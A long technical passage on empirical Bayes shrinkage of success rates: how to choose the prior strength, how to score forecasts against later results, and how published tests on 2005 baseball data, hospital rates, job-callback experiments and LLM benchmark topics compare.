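The methods gave different results when the number of trials was related to the true rates. In one simulation each unit's true rate was 1/n, and in another the units with long records mostly had low rates. In both, fitting K and m by likelihood or moments gave a higher error than necessary, however many units there were. Minimizing the risk estimate still gave the best values.

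The different weights for long and short records explain how this can happen. Suppose every unit comes from a population with a mean of 0.30. Half have 10 trials each and true rates that are close together (K = 100), and half have 1,000 trials each and true rates that are widely spread (K = 10). With many units, marginal likelihood gives a single K of about 12, because the long records dominate it. But K mainly affects forecasts for the short records, and a single K of about 73 minimizes the error. The average squared error is 0.0026 with K at about 12 and 0.0011 with K at about 73.

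In baseball, sample size is related to the true rate because better hitters get more at-bats. Xie and colleagues used Brown's 2005 data to forecast second-half batting averages from the first half. For all players together, the squared error as a fraction of the raw rate's was 0.90 for a likelihood method, 0.59 for a moment method and 0.42 for weights of n/(n + K) with K tuned by the risk estimate. For non-pitchers alone, the figures were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.28. The likelihood and moment methods assumed normal data on the arcsine scale, so the differences don't come from the tuning alone. A more elaborate method that estimates the whole distribution of true rates reached 0.31 on all players.

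The risk estimate also does well in theory when there are many units. Xie and colleagues prove that if every unit has at least two trials, no other way of choosing K and m has a lower average squared error as N grows. This is consistent with Gutmann's proof that Stein's paradox is impossible for success rates, because that proof applies to a fixed number of units. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, about 100 units were enough for competitive results. *Optimal shrinkage estimation in heteroscedastic hierarchical linear models* (2015) extends the approach to normal data with regression models, where the best estimators for large N also come from the risk estimate rather than empirical Bayes.

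With a few dozen units, hierarchical Bayes is still preferable, because the estimated error curve is mostly noise. With hundreds of units of unequal length, the forecaster can compare the K from the risk estimate with the K from marginal likelihood. Either will do if they are close, but the K from the risk estimate is safer if they differ a lot.

### Flat error curves

The error curve is usually flat near its minimum. If the right prior strength is K but the forecaster uses cK, the average squared error exceeds its minimum by at most a fraction (c − 1)²/(4c), whatever the number of trials. Doubling or halving K raises the error by at most 12.5%, and a factor of 1.5 in either direction raises it by at most about 4%. A factor of four can raise it by up to 56%.

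A coarse grid is therefore good enough, and there is no need to search for K to the nearest whole number. If each value on the grid is twice the one before, some value is within a factor of √2 of the best K, so using it raises forecast error by at most about 3%.

But the flatness also means that small amounts of noise decide which K forecasts best. A K of 80 may do better than 40 on one random split and worse on the next. The forecaster can repeat the thinning, or resample units with replacement, and see how much the best K changes. If it moves between neighbouring values, any of them will give similar forecasts, but none is a reliable estimate of how much the true rates differ. If it jumps between a small K and infinity, the forecaster can't tell from the data whether individual records are worth using.

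### Reusing the tuning data as the test

The selected K's score is too optimistic. Every score on the grid contains noise, and the lowest tends to belong to a K that both forecasts well and benefited from the noise. Although a risk estimate is unbiased for each K separately, its minimum over the grid is biased downward.

Tibshirani and Rosset calculate the size of this bias for normal measurements shrunk toward a fixed target. In total squared error, it is at most four times the sampling variance of one measurement, which is 4/N of the raw measurements' total error, or 20% with 20 units and 0.8% with 500. The tuned forecasts' expected error can exceed that of the best fixed amount of shrinkage by at most the same quantity. So with many units, tuning does little harm to the forecasts, and the main danger is trusting the biased score.

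A forecaster who tries ten values of K on the second half of a season can't report the best value's score on that half as a fair test, and the problem grows if the same half is also used to choose between methods. The final comparison needs results that played no part in any choice. With dated records, this means tuning on one pair of periods and testing on a later pair. With totals, thinning can produce three independent parts, for example 12 of a unit's 20 trials for fitting, 4 for choosing K and 4 for the test. In both cases m must be computed from the fitting part alone, since an average that includes the test successes contains a little information about the results being forecast.

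## How should shrunken forecasts be scored against later results?

Later results depend partly on luck, even when the forecasts didn't use them. If a unit's true success rate is 0.30, a forecast of 0.30 is correct but will look badly wrong if the unit succeeds in 5 of its next 10 trials.

### Luck in the later results

Let f be the forecast, p the unit's true rate and r its raw rate over t later trials. The miss, f − r, is the forecast's error about the true rate, f − p, plus the later luck, p − r. The luck averages zero and is independent of the forecast, so the squares of the two parts add:

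expected squared forecast error = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)/t.

The second term is the same for every forecasting method, so it doesn't change which method has the lowest expected score. It does make the percentage differences between methods look smaller. The table shows this for the running example, with m = 0.30, K = 40, 10 trials before the forecast and 10 after it.

| Forecast | Error about true rate | Luck in later rate | Expected score |
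|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.0205 | 0.0205 | 0.0410 |
| Grand mean | 0.0051 | 0.0205 | 0.0256 |
| Shrunken rate | 0.0041 | 0.0205 | 0.0246 |

The shrunken rate's error is 80% lower than the raw rate's when measured against the true rate, but its score against later results is only 40% lower. Compared with the grand mean, its error is 20% lower and its score is 4% lower. The differences in score are smaller because later results include random variation, so even a forecaster who knew every true rate would score 0.0205.

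To correct for this, Brown subtracts the squared error expected from luck, estimated as r(1 − r)/t for each unit, from a method's total squared error. He then divides the result by the corrected total for the raw rate, so the raw rate always scores 1 and a perfect forecaster would score about 0. In the example, the grand mean scores 0.25 and the shrunken rate 0.20. When later records are short, r(1 − r)/t is slightly too small on average, and dividing by t − 1 instead of t removes the bias.

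The correction for luck in the later results can be large even with months of data. In Brown's test on the 2005 season, luck in the second half accounted for 1.766 of the raw rates' expected score of 3.566 on his arcsine scale. A method that halved the raw rates' error in estimating the true rates would have lowered the uncorrected score by only a quarter.

For the 18 batters of 1970, luck in the rest of the season accounts for about 0.012 of each method's total squared error. Subtracting it leaves about 0.063 for the raw rates, 0.012 for the grand mean and 0.009 for the James–Stein forecasts. The James–Stein improvement over the raw rates rises from a factor of 3.5 to about 7. These figures are rough because the correction subtracts the average effect of luck, which can differ from its actual effect that season. With few units, a corrected total can be negative.

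Ranking forecasting methods doesn't require correcting for the sampling variance in later results. Chen and Lei score each forecast by f² − 2fr, where f is the forecast and r is the later observed rate. This is the squared forecast error without r², which is the same for all methods. If p is the true rate, the score's expected value is (f − p)² − p², so the difference between two methods' scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in their squared errors about the true rates. The score needs only one later trial per unit, whereas estimating the sampling variance takes at least two.

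### Two baselines

Beating the raw rate proves little when records are short. In the running example, the grand mean has a quarter of the raw rate's error, even though it ignores differences between individual records. A method with a K ten times too large would also beat the raw rate easily, because its forecasts would be close to the grand mean. A method must also beat the grand mean to show that the individual records improved its forecasts.

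With long records, the raw rate becomes a harder baseline to beat than the grand mean. A forecaster who doesn't know K can't tell in advance which baseline will be better, so a test should include both, with the grand mean calculated from the earlier period alone.

Weather forecasters have a similar pair of baselines. *Climatology* forecasts the long-run average, like the grand mean, and *persistence* forecasts that the latest conditions will continue, like the raw rate. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, defines a forecast's skill as its accuracy relative to a reference forecast such as these. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argues for a stricter reference, the best weighted average of the two. This average is more accurate than either baseline alone, so measuring against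 it lowers the apparent skill of many forecasts. Meteorologists had known this for about 30 years, but Murphy found that the knowledge had little effect on how they scored forecasts.

That weighted average is the weather-forecasting equivalent of a shrunken rate. By Murphy's reasoning, a more elaborate method for success rates should have to beat the shrunken rate (y + Km)/(n + K), as well as the raw rate and the grand mean.

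### How the choice of loss changes the verdict

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. It penalizes a wrong forecast of 0 much more heavily than squared error does. If a unit has no successes in 5 trials, its raw rate gives a later success a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one such success makes the total score minus infinity, however good the other forecasts were.

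This would happen often in practice. In the running example, about 19% of units have no successes in their first 5 trials, and each of these has a 27% chance of succeeding on the next one. With 100 units, at least one such success is almost certain. The log score therefore requires some shrinkage, though a tiny amount is enough to avoid an infinite penalty. With K = 0.1, the forecast after 0 successes in 5 trials is 0.006, and a success then scores −5.1. With K = 40, the forecast is 0.267 and the same success scores −1.3. Squared error doesn't require shrinkage because the raw rate's error is always finite, though it is usually larger than the shrunken forecast's.

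For a single future trial, squared error and the log score are both best on average when the forecast is the posterior mean, but they can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. Suppose a unit's true rate is 0.02. Compared with forecasting 0.02, a forecast of 0.0001 adds 0.0004 to the average squared error, and a forecast of 0.10 adds 0.0064, so the first forecast does better. Under the log score the second does better, because it adds only 0.051 to the average loss per trial, while the first adds 0.086. The log score is the better choice when wrongly calling an event almost impossible would be very harmful.

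Nguyen and colleagues consider a third loss, squared error divided by p(1 − p), which makes errors count for more when the true rate is near 0 or 1. The raw rate's expected loss is then 1/n at every true rate. For the shrunken rate it is

n/(n + K)² + K²(p − m)²/[(n + K)² × p(1 − p)].

With a fixed prior, the second term grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so the worst-case loss is infinite. With 10 trials, m = 0.30 and K = 40, the shrunken forecast has a loss of 0.004 for a unit with a true rate of 0.30, compared with 0.1 for the raw rate. The shrunken forecast's loss rises to 5.4 for a unit with a true rate of 0.01.

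But an infinite worst case matters little if the units that produce it are very rare. Averaged over the Beta population in the example, the shrunken rate's loss is 0.021, still 79% lower than the raw rate's. The best forecast under this loss is the peak of the posterior, which differs slightly from the mean.

### No pooling, complete pooling and partial pooling

The Stan case study applies the log score to the 18 batters. It fits four models to each player's first 45 at-bats and calculates the probability each model gave to the hits in the rest of the season. Its no-pooling model puts a uniform prior on every player's true rate, which shrinks each forecast slightly toward 0.50. One of the two partial-pooling models uses a Beta prior, and the other uses a normal prior on the log odds. A later version of the case study repeats the comparison with different priors and adds up the scores player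 by player.

| Model | Original log score | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −97.2 | −81.5 |
| Complete pooling | −74.7 | −73.1 |
| Partial pooling, Beta prior | −74.3 | not fitted |
| Partial pooling, log odds | −71.6 | −71.8 |

No pooling is clearly the worst. The Beta model's lead of 0.4 over complete pooling means it gave the later results about 1.5 times the probability that complete pooling did, although the case study's text ranks the two models in the opposite order. A lead this small may well be simulation error, because a few of the 10,000 simulated draws dominate the calculation. The log-odds model has a larger lead, but it also shrinks more, with player estimates from 0.24 to 0.29, compared with 0.22 to 0.32 for the Beta model. Its better score is therefore weak evidence that the normal shape suits batters better.

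An error in the data makes the comparison between partial and complete pooling even less certain. The Williams in Efron and Morris's table batted 0.256 for the rest of the season, but both versions of the case study give him 195 hits in 591 at-bats, or 0.330, which appears to be the record of another player with the same surname. The error worsens complete pooling's score the most, because its forecast for him is the narrowest. By a rough calculation, using the correct average would remove nearly all of partial pooling's lead in the later version.

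The log score also requires averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm, because a model's forecast is an average over many plausible true rates. Reversing the order changes the later version's scores to −81.8 for complete pooling, −99.6 for partial pooling and −207.8 for no pooling. Complete pooling then looks far better than partial pooling, because the reversed order penalises a model's uncertainty about the true rates.

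### Which units count, and for how much

An average over units gives a player with 11 at-bats the same weight as one with 300. This is reasonable when each unit needs its own decision, as when a regulator rates hospitals. If an error does more harm when more patients are treated, weighting by trials is more appropriate.

The choice of weights can change which forecast has the lower error. Suppose half the units in the running example have 10 trials and half have 1,000. With equal weights, the grand mean has about half the raw rate's average squared error. With weights proportional to trials, it has about 13 times the raw rate's error, because the raw rates of the units with 1,000 trials are very accurate. The shrunken rate's average squared error is lower than the raw rate's by 79% with equal weights and by 42% with weights proportional to trials.

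Brown reports the error both with equal weights and with players weighted by first-half at-bats. He uses first-half at-bats because the second-half number isn't known when the forecast is made. Forecasting the plain average of all players had a corrected error 0.85 times that of the raw rate with equal weights, but 1.12 times with weights by at-bats. Forecasting an average weighted by at-bats instead lowered the 1.12 to 0.74. A baseline should therefore use the same weights as the score, or it will be too easy to beat.

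Units that drop out get no weight in the score. Brown made forecasts for 567 batters but could score only the 499 with at least 11 at-bats in both halves of the season. When he used the first five months to predict the last month, the number of pitchers fell from 102 to 39, and he left pitchers out of that comparison because the remaining 39 no longer resembled the original group.

Dropouts do little to distort the scoring of shrunken forecasts if dropping out depends only on the early record, because the forecasts already take that record into account. They can bias the scoring when managers use other information about the units to decide which ones to drop. In the toy population, half the units have a true rate of 0.20 and half have 0.40. If all the better units survive but only half of the worse ones do, the survivors' shrunken rates after 10 early trials average 0.311, while their true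 rates average 0.333. The forecasts look too low, even though they would be right on average if every unit had survived.

Requiring a minimum number of later trials can cause a similar bias. If managers bench players who start the second half badly, the requirement excludes some of them because of bad luck in that half. Scoring every unit that has at least one later trial reduces the problem, and f² − 2fr makes this possible. The forecaster should also report how many units dropped out and how their early rates compared with those of the remaining units. Data thinning avoids dropouts, but it can't test forecasts of a later period.

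### Is the difference real?

When two methods forecast the same units, they are scored against the same later results, so the comparison should be paired. For each unit, the forecaster subtracts one method's squared forecast error from the other's. The forecaster then draws as many units as the data contain, at random with replacement, adds up their differences, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the totals shows how much the result depends on which units were in the data. Resampling single trials would miss this, because it would keep the same units every time.

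For the 18 batters, the total squared error of the shrunken rates is 0.054 lower than that of the raw rates, with a standard error of about 0.017. It is only 0.003 lower than that of the grand mean, with a standard error of about 0.006, and the grand mean has the lower error in roughly 30% of resamples. Leaving out Clemente would also give the grand mean the lower error. The data provide good evidence that the raw rates were worse than the shrunken rates, but almost none that using the individual records improved on the grand mean. The later version of the Stan case study found the same pattern using only the first 45 at-bats. Relative to complete pooling, partial pooling scored −0.1 with a standard error of 0.5, and no pooling scored −6.0 with a standard error of 2.6.

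Even hundreds of units may be too few to separate good methods. Brown simulated seasons with 486 batters and found that the differences in error between methods other than the raw rate had standard deviations of about 0.05 to 0.20, as fractions of the raw rate's error. Many of the differences in his real data were smaller than that, and he doubted that the ranking of these methods would hold in other seasons. He was certain only that the raw rate was the worst.

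Resampling players from one season also can't show how much results vary between seasons. If a new rule or a different ball changes every player's rate at once, the forecasts will tend to be all too high or all too low, and resampling players won't account for that shared error. A forecaster with several seasons of data can resample whole seasons instead, or at least check whether the same method scores best in most of them.

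## What happened when shrunken rates were tested on later outcomes?

Efron and Morris's 18 batters were too few to show whether shrunken rates forecast better than the grand mean, a single average for everyone. Brown's test on the 2005 baseball season had about 30 times as many players, and many later papers have tested their methods on the same data. Every shrinkage method in Brown's test beat the raw averages, by 10% to almost 50%, but two did worse than the grand mean.

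### Half a season of baseball

Brown used each player's record from April to June to forecast his batting average from July to the start of October. Brown used 567 players for the fit and scored the forecasts for the 499 of them who had enough at-bats in both halves. The forecasts used no data from earlier seasons.

None of the methods had a Beta prior. They all worked on arcsine-transformed averages, which are roughly normal, and differed in the next step:

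- The moment and likelihood methods assumed a normal prior and estimated its mean and variance from the data.
- Hierarchical Bayes put flat priors on that mean and variance and averaged over them.
- The James–Stein formula moved every player the same fraction of the way to the centre, however many at-bats he had.
- A nonparametric method assumed no particular shape for the prior. It smoothed the observed averages into a density curve and moved each player's average toward values where the curve was higher.

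The results are still relevant to Beta shrinkage because the weights have the same form. On the transformed scale, the sampling variance of a player's average is about 1/(4n), so under a normal prior with variance τ², that average gets a weight of n/(n + K), with K = 1/(4τ²).

The table gives each method's squared error as a fraction of the raw averages' error, after the correction for luck in the second half. For the last two columns, Brown refitted every method separately for non-pitchers and pitchers, using each group's own mean as the baseline. The scores cover 435 of the 486 non-pitchers and 64 of the 81 pitchers.

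| Forecast | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the group | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.884 | 0.391 | 0.128 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Nonparametric | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

For all players together, the nonparametric method's error was 49% lower than the raw averages' and 40% lower than the grand mean's. James–Stein did nearly as well. The methods ranked in the same order when scored on ordinary batting averages instead of transformed ones.

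Players' abilities seem to have changed little between the two halves, which favoured any forecast based on past records. The non-pitchers' mean fell from 0.255 to 0.252 and the pitchers' from 0.153 to 0.145. Brown also compared the halves for each of 496 batters and found no clear case of a change in ability.

### Why the likelihood method failed

The likelihood method and hierarchical Bayes both did worse than the grand mean, even though statisticians usually regard them as more refined than the method of moments. Brown attributes this to the link between batting ability and playing time. Pitchers averaged 25 at-bats in the first half, while non-pitchers averaged 158. Even among non-pitchers, better hitters tended to have more at-bats.

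Players with long records dominate the likelihood estimate of the spread, and they were mostly good hitters with similar averages. The estimated spread was therefore too small, and the method moved nearly every player's estimate almost all the way to the centre. The moment method, which weights all players equally, gave a larger spread and shrank the estimates less.

The centre was also wrong for players with short records, whose forecasts depended on it most. The likelihood method's centre corresponds to a batting average of about 0.266, compared with about 0.237 for the plain mean on the same scale. A pitcher with a short record therefore got a forecast not far below 0.266, but pitchers as a group went on to bat 0.145. This helps explain how the method could do worse than the grand mean, although Brown considers the error in the spread more important.

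A second scoring of the same forecasts supports the diagnosis. When Brown weighted players by their first-half at-bats, so that pitchers counted for little, the likelihood method's relative error fell from 0.902 to 0.607, slightly below the moment method's 0.626. James–Stein had the lowest error, at 0.502. The likelihood method also did well among pitchers alone, where at-bats and batting averages were almost unrelated.

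The averages of all players together didn't follow a normal curve either, because pitchers and non-pitchers formed two overlapping groups. But the moment and James–Stein methods used the same normal assumption and did much better, so the prior's shape can't be the main reason for the difference. A Beta prior wouldn't have fixed the problem, since fitting one by likelihood gave poor forecasts for the same reason in the simulations by Xie and colleagues.

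### Pitchers and non-pitchers apart

Within each group, the group mean was about as accurate as any of the shrinkage methods. For non-pitchers, the best shrinkage method had a relative error of 0.359, against 0.378 for the group mean. For pitchers, the errors were 0.117 and 0.127. Chance could easily produce gaps this small in one season. The nonparametric method was the worst of the shrinkage methods for pitchers, probably because 81 short records are too few to estimate a density curve.

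Forecasting every pitcher at the pitchers' mean and everyone else at the non-pitchers' mean was more accurate than any method that ignored position. Its relative error over all players was about 0.29, by a rough calculation from the raw error that the binomial model predicts for each group, while the best method that ignored position had 0.508. Much of the apparent success of shrinkage on the full data came from partly separating pitchers from other players. Brown attributes the nonparametric method's good score to this, because the method didn't pull very low averages strongly toward the overall mean.

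Individual records did carry some information. In simulated seasons for non-pitchers, James–Stein's relative error averaged 0.10 lower than the group mean's, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The real gap of 0.019 was within one standard deviation of that average, so it was a fairly ordinary result for a method that does help. The individual records also look more useful when players with more at-bats count for more. By that measure, the shrinkage methods had relative errors of 0.47 to 0.53 for non-pitchers, compared with 0.56 for a mean weighted by at-bats. For pitchers, the errors were 0.19 for the moment method and 0.18 for the likelihood method, compared with 0.26 for the mean.

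Brown also estimated how long a record would have to be before a player's raw average forecast as well as the group mean. For all players together, it was about 3.6 months, or slightly more than half a season. For non-pitchers it was a season and a half, and for pitchers more than three seasons, assuming their ability stayed constant for that long. The more alike the units in a group are, the longer their records must be before their raw averages forecast better than the group mean.

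### One month and five months

Raw averages from April alone forecast the rest of the season very badly. Forecasting the grand mean for every player gave 25% of their error, compared with 24.0% for the moment method, 21.8% for James–Stein and 16.9% for the nonparametric method. The moment method's use of individual records therefore removed only one percentage point more of the error than the grand mean did. For records this short, Brown recommends forecasting the mean of the player's group, pitchers or non-pitchers.

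Brown then used the first five months to forecast the last one, for non-pitchers with more than 25 at-bats. The group mean did hardly better than the raw averages, with a relative error of 0.955. The relative error was 0.944 for the nonparametric method, 0.904 for the moment method and 0.808 for James–Stein.

In theory, combining the raw rate and the mean halves the error when the two are equally accurate, but the best method here reduced it by only 19%. The link between at-bats and ability, which affected all these methods, may explain part of the shortfall. Chance may also explain part of it, because players have few at-bats in a single month, which makes the scores noisy.

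### Later methods on the same season

The likelihood forecasts were less accurate because the method ignored the relationship between players' at-bats and their ability, which later methods used. Jiang and Zhang (2010), in *Empirical Bayes in-season prediction of baseball batting averages*, included at-bats as a predictor and estimated the distribution of the remaining differences between players without assuming its shape. *Approximate nonparametric maximum likelihood inference for mixture models via convex optimization* (2016) reports a relative error of 0.30 for their method for all players.

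The 2016 paper's own method reached 0.29. It models each player as having an unknown rate of getting at-bats and an unknown true batting average, and estimates the joint distribution of the two over all players on a 30 by 30 grid. It fits the counts directly, without an arcsine transformation. The estimated distribution had two humps, one of which included the pitchers. The method moves the forecast for a player with 15 at-bats toward the lower averages of other players with few at-bats. It was about as accurate as the two group means, without using information about who was a pitcher.

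The table compares these methods with four others. Muralidharan (2010) fitted a mixture of Beta distributions to the counts. Xie and colleagues tuned the shrunken-rate formula using an estimate of its error. The table also includes an earlier version of their flexible weights, for normal data. *Estimating the Mean and Variance of a High-dimensional Normal Distribution* (2018) used a mixture prior for normal data.

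| Method | All players | Non-pitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of Beta priors | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Shrunken rate, m and K tuned on estimated error | 0.42 | 0.28 | – |
| Flexible weights tuned on estimated error | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Mixture prior for normal data | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Free-form distribution, at-bats as predictor | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Joint distribution of at-bats and averages | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

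Muralidharan's mixture of Betas can represent a prior with two peaks, but when tested on all players together it did no better than the moment method. It treats the number of at-bats as uninformative about ability, and the methods that model the relationship between the two had about half its error.

Several of these methods also clearly beat the group mean among non-pitchers, which none of the methods in the original test had done. An error of 0.26 is about 30% below the group mean's 0.378. Fitting the flexible weights separately to pitchers and non-pitchers would give a relative error of about 0.20 over all players, compared with about 0.29 for the two group means. So even after the groups are separated, a good method can use individual records to improve the forecasts.

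These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. At least eight papers have scored methods on the second half of 2005, and the lowest scores from so many attempts will include some luck. An extreme case is Martin (2012), *Asymptotically optimal nonparametric empirical Bayes via predictive recursion*, which updates an estimate of the prior one player at a time, using a tuning constant to control how quickly the updates shrink. Martin chose the constant that gave the lowest error on the second-half results, separately for pitchers and non-pitchers, so his relative errors of 0.096 and 0.353 don't fairly measure how well the method forecasts.

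### How many tests used a Beta prior?

Only three of the baseball tests with published scores used a Beta prior. In the Stan case study of the 18 batters, the Beta model's log score was barely better than that of complete pooling. The other two tests, of Muralidharan's mixture and the tuned formula of Xie and colleagues, used the 2005 season. Of the three, only the test by Xie and colleagues applied the simple forecast (y + Km)/(n + K), with one estimated m and one estimated K, to hundreds of units. Their formula also had a lower error than the more elaborate mixture, both for all players and for non-pitchers.

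None of the three evaluates the most common method, which is to fit a single Beta prior by beta-binomial likelihood and use the resulting posterior means. The evidence for that method is indirect and comes from theory, simulations, and methods based on the normal distribution that use nearly the same weights.

An app in the software package ShinyBaseball repeats the exercise for the 2019 season and lets users choose the date that splits the season. For non-pitchers and a split at July 1, it estimates a centre of 0.251 and a K of 264 at-bats. This K is close to the value of about 230 implied by the spread Brown used to simulate non-pitchers for 2005. The app's documentation reports a much smaller total squared error for the shrunken rates than for the raw ones, but does not include the grand mean in the comparison.

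A prior can forecast well even when its shape is implausible, so low squared error is weak evidence that the shape is right. Martin plotted the mixture of Betas that Muralidharan had fitted to the pitchers and found that it put most of them in a group of unusually strong hitters. For non-pitchers, it made Ichiro Suzuki's career average of 0.324 an extreme outlier, although many players regularly hit above 0.300. Yet the mixture had a lower error for non-pitchers than every other method in Martin's comparison, including his own.

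### Learning from the previous season

The methods so far had to infer how much to shrink from the scatter of the first-half averages, but a forecaster with data from an earlier season can measure it. In *Simply Better*, Neal, Tan and colleagues (2010) fitted two linear regressions to players' averages from the two halves of 2004 and used them to forecast the second half of 2005. The regressions did better than three of Brown's methods on four measures of error. They also did better when the three methods had the same amount of data, and when forecasting on-base percentage, which counts walks as well as hits.

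This result is not really evidence against shrinkage, because a regression of later averages on earlier ones also pulls extreme averages toward the middle whenever its slope is below 1. The regression estimates that slope from real changes between two periods, without assuming that luck is exactly binomial or that at-bats are unrelated to ability. When a forecaster has past records with known outcomes, it makes sense to fit such a regression to check K.

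### Colleges, jobs and schools

Chen and Lei applied their method, which puts the same weight λ on every unit's raw rate, to three data sets from economics and education. They also let the forecasts depend on the predictions of a separate model based on other facts about each unit. The three fitted weights range from 0 to almost 1.

In the first data set, which covers 423 US colleges, a success is a student who became an inventor, judging by patent records. About 0.56% of students did. The fitted λ was 0.98, so the method left the colleges' raw rates almost unchanged, but the data were precise enough to reject both the raw rates and the overall rate as the best forecast.

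The second comes from an experiment in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. Each of 9,821 jobs received four applications with distinctively white names and four with distinctively Black names, and the goal was to estimate the gap between the two callback rates. With so few applications per job, the fitted λ was 0, meaning that the method gave a job's own record no weight and relied on the overall gap and the separate model. Chen and Lei could not rule out that the overall gap alone was the best forecast for every job.

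The third dataset covers the gap in test pass rates between socioeconomically advantaged and disadvantaged pupils at 6,398 schools. More than 30% of the schools had fewer than 100 pupils in at least one group. λ was 0.64. The weight on the separate model, which used only the type of school, was −4.5, so schools of a type with a larger gap got a smaller forecast. This is hard to interpret and is a reason for caution about the fit.

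Chen and Lei set aside one white and one Black applicant per job to score the forecasts, and used data thinning to hold out about a fifth of the trials in the other two data sets. The table shows the average squared errors on these held-out results. The competing methods all shrink the rates too, but treat them as normal with known variances.

| Method | Colleges (× 10⁻⁵) | Jobs | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
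| Risk estimate, toward the grand mean | 2.894 | 0.1260 | 0.0249 |
| Risk estimate, toward the average model prediction | 2.894 | 0.1260 | 0.0258 |
| Risk estimate, toward a fitted centre | 2.941 | 0.1257 | 0.0258 |
| Normal prior that depends on precision | 2.905 | – | 0.0258 |
| Free-form prior that depends on precision | 3.438 | – | 0.0259 |
| Chen and Lei's common weight | 2.867 | 0.1204 | 0.0246 |

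Chen and Lei's method had the lowest error each time, by about 1% for colleges and schools and 4% for jobs. These errors include luck in the held-out results. For jobs, each held-out gap comes from two applications, so most of the 0.12 error is luck.

The competing methods were also at a disadvantage in the job data because they estimated each job's variance from only its own three remaining applications per group. If all three applicants within each group got the same answer, the estimated variance was zero and the method treated the observed gap as exact, even though such gaps most needed shrinking. Estimating chance variation from all the jobs would have made the comparison fairer.

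The comparison omits the raw rates and the overall rate, so it shows how shrinkage methods compare with each other but not how much shrinkage improves on either rate. The fitted weights are more informative about this, and they suggest a negligible gain over raw rates for the colleges and a large one for the jobs, where the overall gap alone may have predicted well enough. The held-out trials come from the same period as the rest, so the comparison does not test forecasts of later behaviour by colleges, employers or schools.

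### Hospitals

Hospital statistics already use shrinkage. For example, *An administrative model for benchmarking hospitals on their 30-day sepsis mortality* adjusts each hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were and moves the rates of small hospitals toward the state-wide mean. *Composite quality measures of abdominal surgery at a population level*, a systematic review, describes a score by Dimick and colleagues that combines a hospital's complication rate for one operation with its complication rate for related operations, its patients' length of stay and how often surgeons had to operate again. Empirical Bayes sets the weights to minimise the expected squared prediction error.

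An expected error of this kind is calculated within the model. Testing the forecasts would mean shrinking one year's rates and comparing them with the next year's outcomes. The sepsis study calculated separate rates for 2012 and 2013, which would suit this test, but the comparison would have to use the raw 2013 rates. Shrinking those too would move them toward the grand mean and make the grand mean look like a better forecast than it is. In the running example, with 10 trials in each period, the shrunken forecast has an error of 0.0041 about the true rate, against 0.0051 for the grand mean. Measured against later rates that were also shrunk, the shrunken forecast would have an error of 0.0016, against 0.0010 for the grand mean.

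*Differential Safety Between Top-Ranked Cancer Hospitals and Their Affiliates* warns that shrunken death rates generally make hospitals with few patients look better than they are. This happens if those hospitals have higher true death rates, because the method then pulls their estimates toward an average dominated by hospitals with lower rates. Forecasting pitchers' batting from the averages of regular hitters has the same problem.

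### Accuracy of language models by topic

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested shrinkage on large language models. A unit was one model's performance on one topic, a trial was a question and a success was a correct answer. The test used four small open models and more than a dozen question sets, each divided into 40 to about 200 topics or similar subgroups.

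The researchers drew a sample that left some topics with only about 10 questions, estimated each model's accuracy on every topic, and compared the estimates with its accuracy on the full collection. They repeated this 1,000 times. Their method shrank each raw accuracy toward the prediction of a regression based on the topic, the model and the model's stated confidence in its answers. It used the weights of a normal model and had no Beta prior.

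On the multiple-choice collections, the shrunken estimates had on average 30% lower squared error than the raw accuracies and 20% lower than the regression alone. As expected, they stayed close to the raw accuracy on topics with many questions and close to the regression on topics with 15 or fewer. Their 95% ranges were about 20% narrower than the raw ones, and most contained the full-collection accuracy at least 90% of the time.

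The elaborate regression may not have been necessary. When Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of predictors one at a time, the model's identity and confidence mattered most, while topic information made little difference. The regression's predictions for a given model were similar across topics, so the method was close to shrinking each model's results toward that model's average.

Shrinkage did worse than the raw accuracies in one of the tests that required written answers. On the collection BIG-bench, the raw accuracies had an average squared error of 0.0010, the shrunken ones 0.0016 and the regression 0.0195. Most BIG-bench topics had plenty of questions, so the raw accuracies were already very good, and the regression was a poor target to shrink toward. On TriviaQA, shrinkage reduced the error from 0.0122 to 0.0096.

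The full collections measured true accuracy much better than a small later sample would have, but they included the sampled questions, which slightly favours the raw accuracies. The test measures only sampling error, not how well past accuracy predicts performance on newly written questions. The four models are much weaker than current ones, but the case for shrinkage depends on the number of questions per topic and the spread of accuracy between topics, and both can be similar for a stronger model.

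### The gains side by side

The table gives the gain of the best shrinkage method in each test. A forecaster wouldn't have known in advance which method would do best, so the figures somewhat overstate the gain a forecaster could have expected. The baseball figures exclude luck in the later results, while those for jobs, schools and colleges include it.

| Test | Trials per unit | Baselines | Reduction in squared error |
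|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, all players | 139 at-bats on average | Raw rate; grand mean | 49%; 40% |
| Brown, non-pitchers | 158 on average | Raw rate; group mean | 64%; 5% |
| Brown, pitchers | 25 on average | Raw rate; group mean | 88%; 8% |
| Brown, first month | One month's at-bats | Raw rate; grand mean | 83%; 32% |
| Brown, first five months, non-pitchers | More than 25 | Raw rate; group mean | 19%; 15% |
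| Jiang and Zhang, all players | 139 on average | Raw rate; grand mean | 70%; 65% |
| Xie and colleagues, tuned m and K, all players | 139 on average | Raw rate; grand mean | 58%; 51% |
| Neal and colleagues | Half a season, plus 2004 data | Three of Brown's methods | Lower on four measures of error |
| Chen and Lei, jobs | 3 applications per group | Best rival shrinkage method | 4% |
| Chen and Lei, schools and colleges | Varies widely | Best rival shrinkage method | 1% each |
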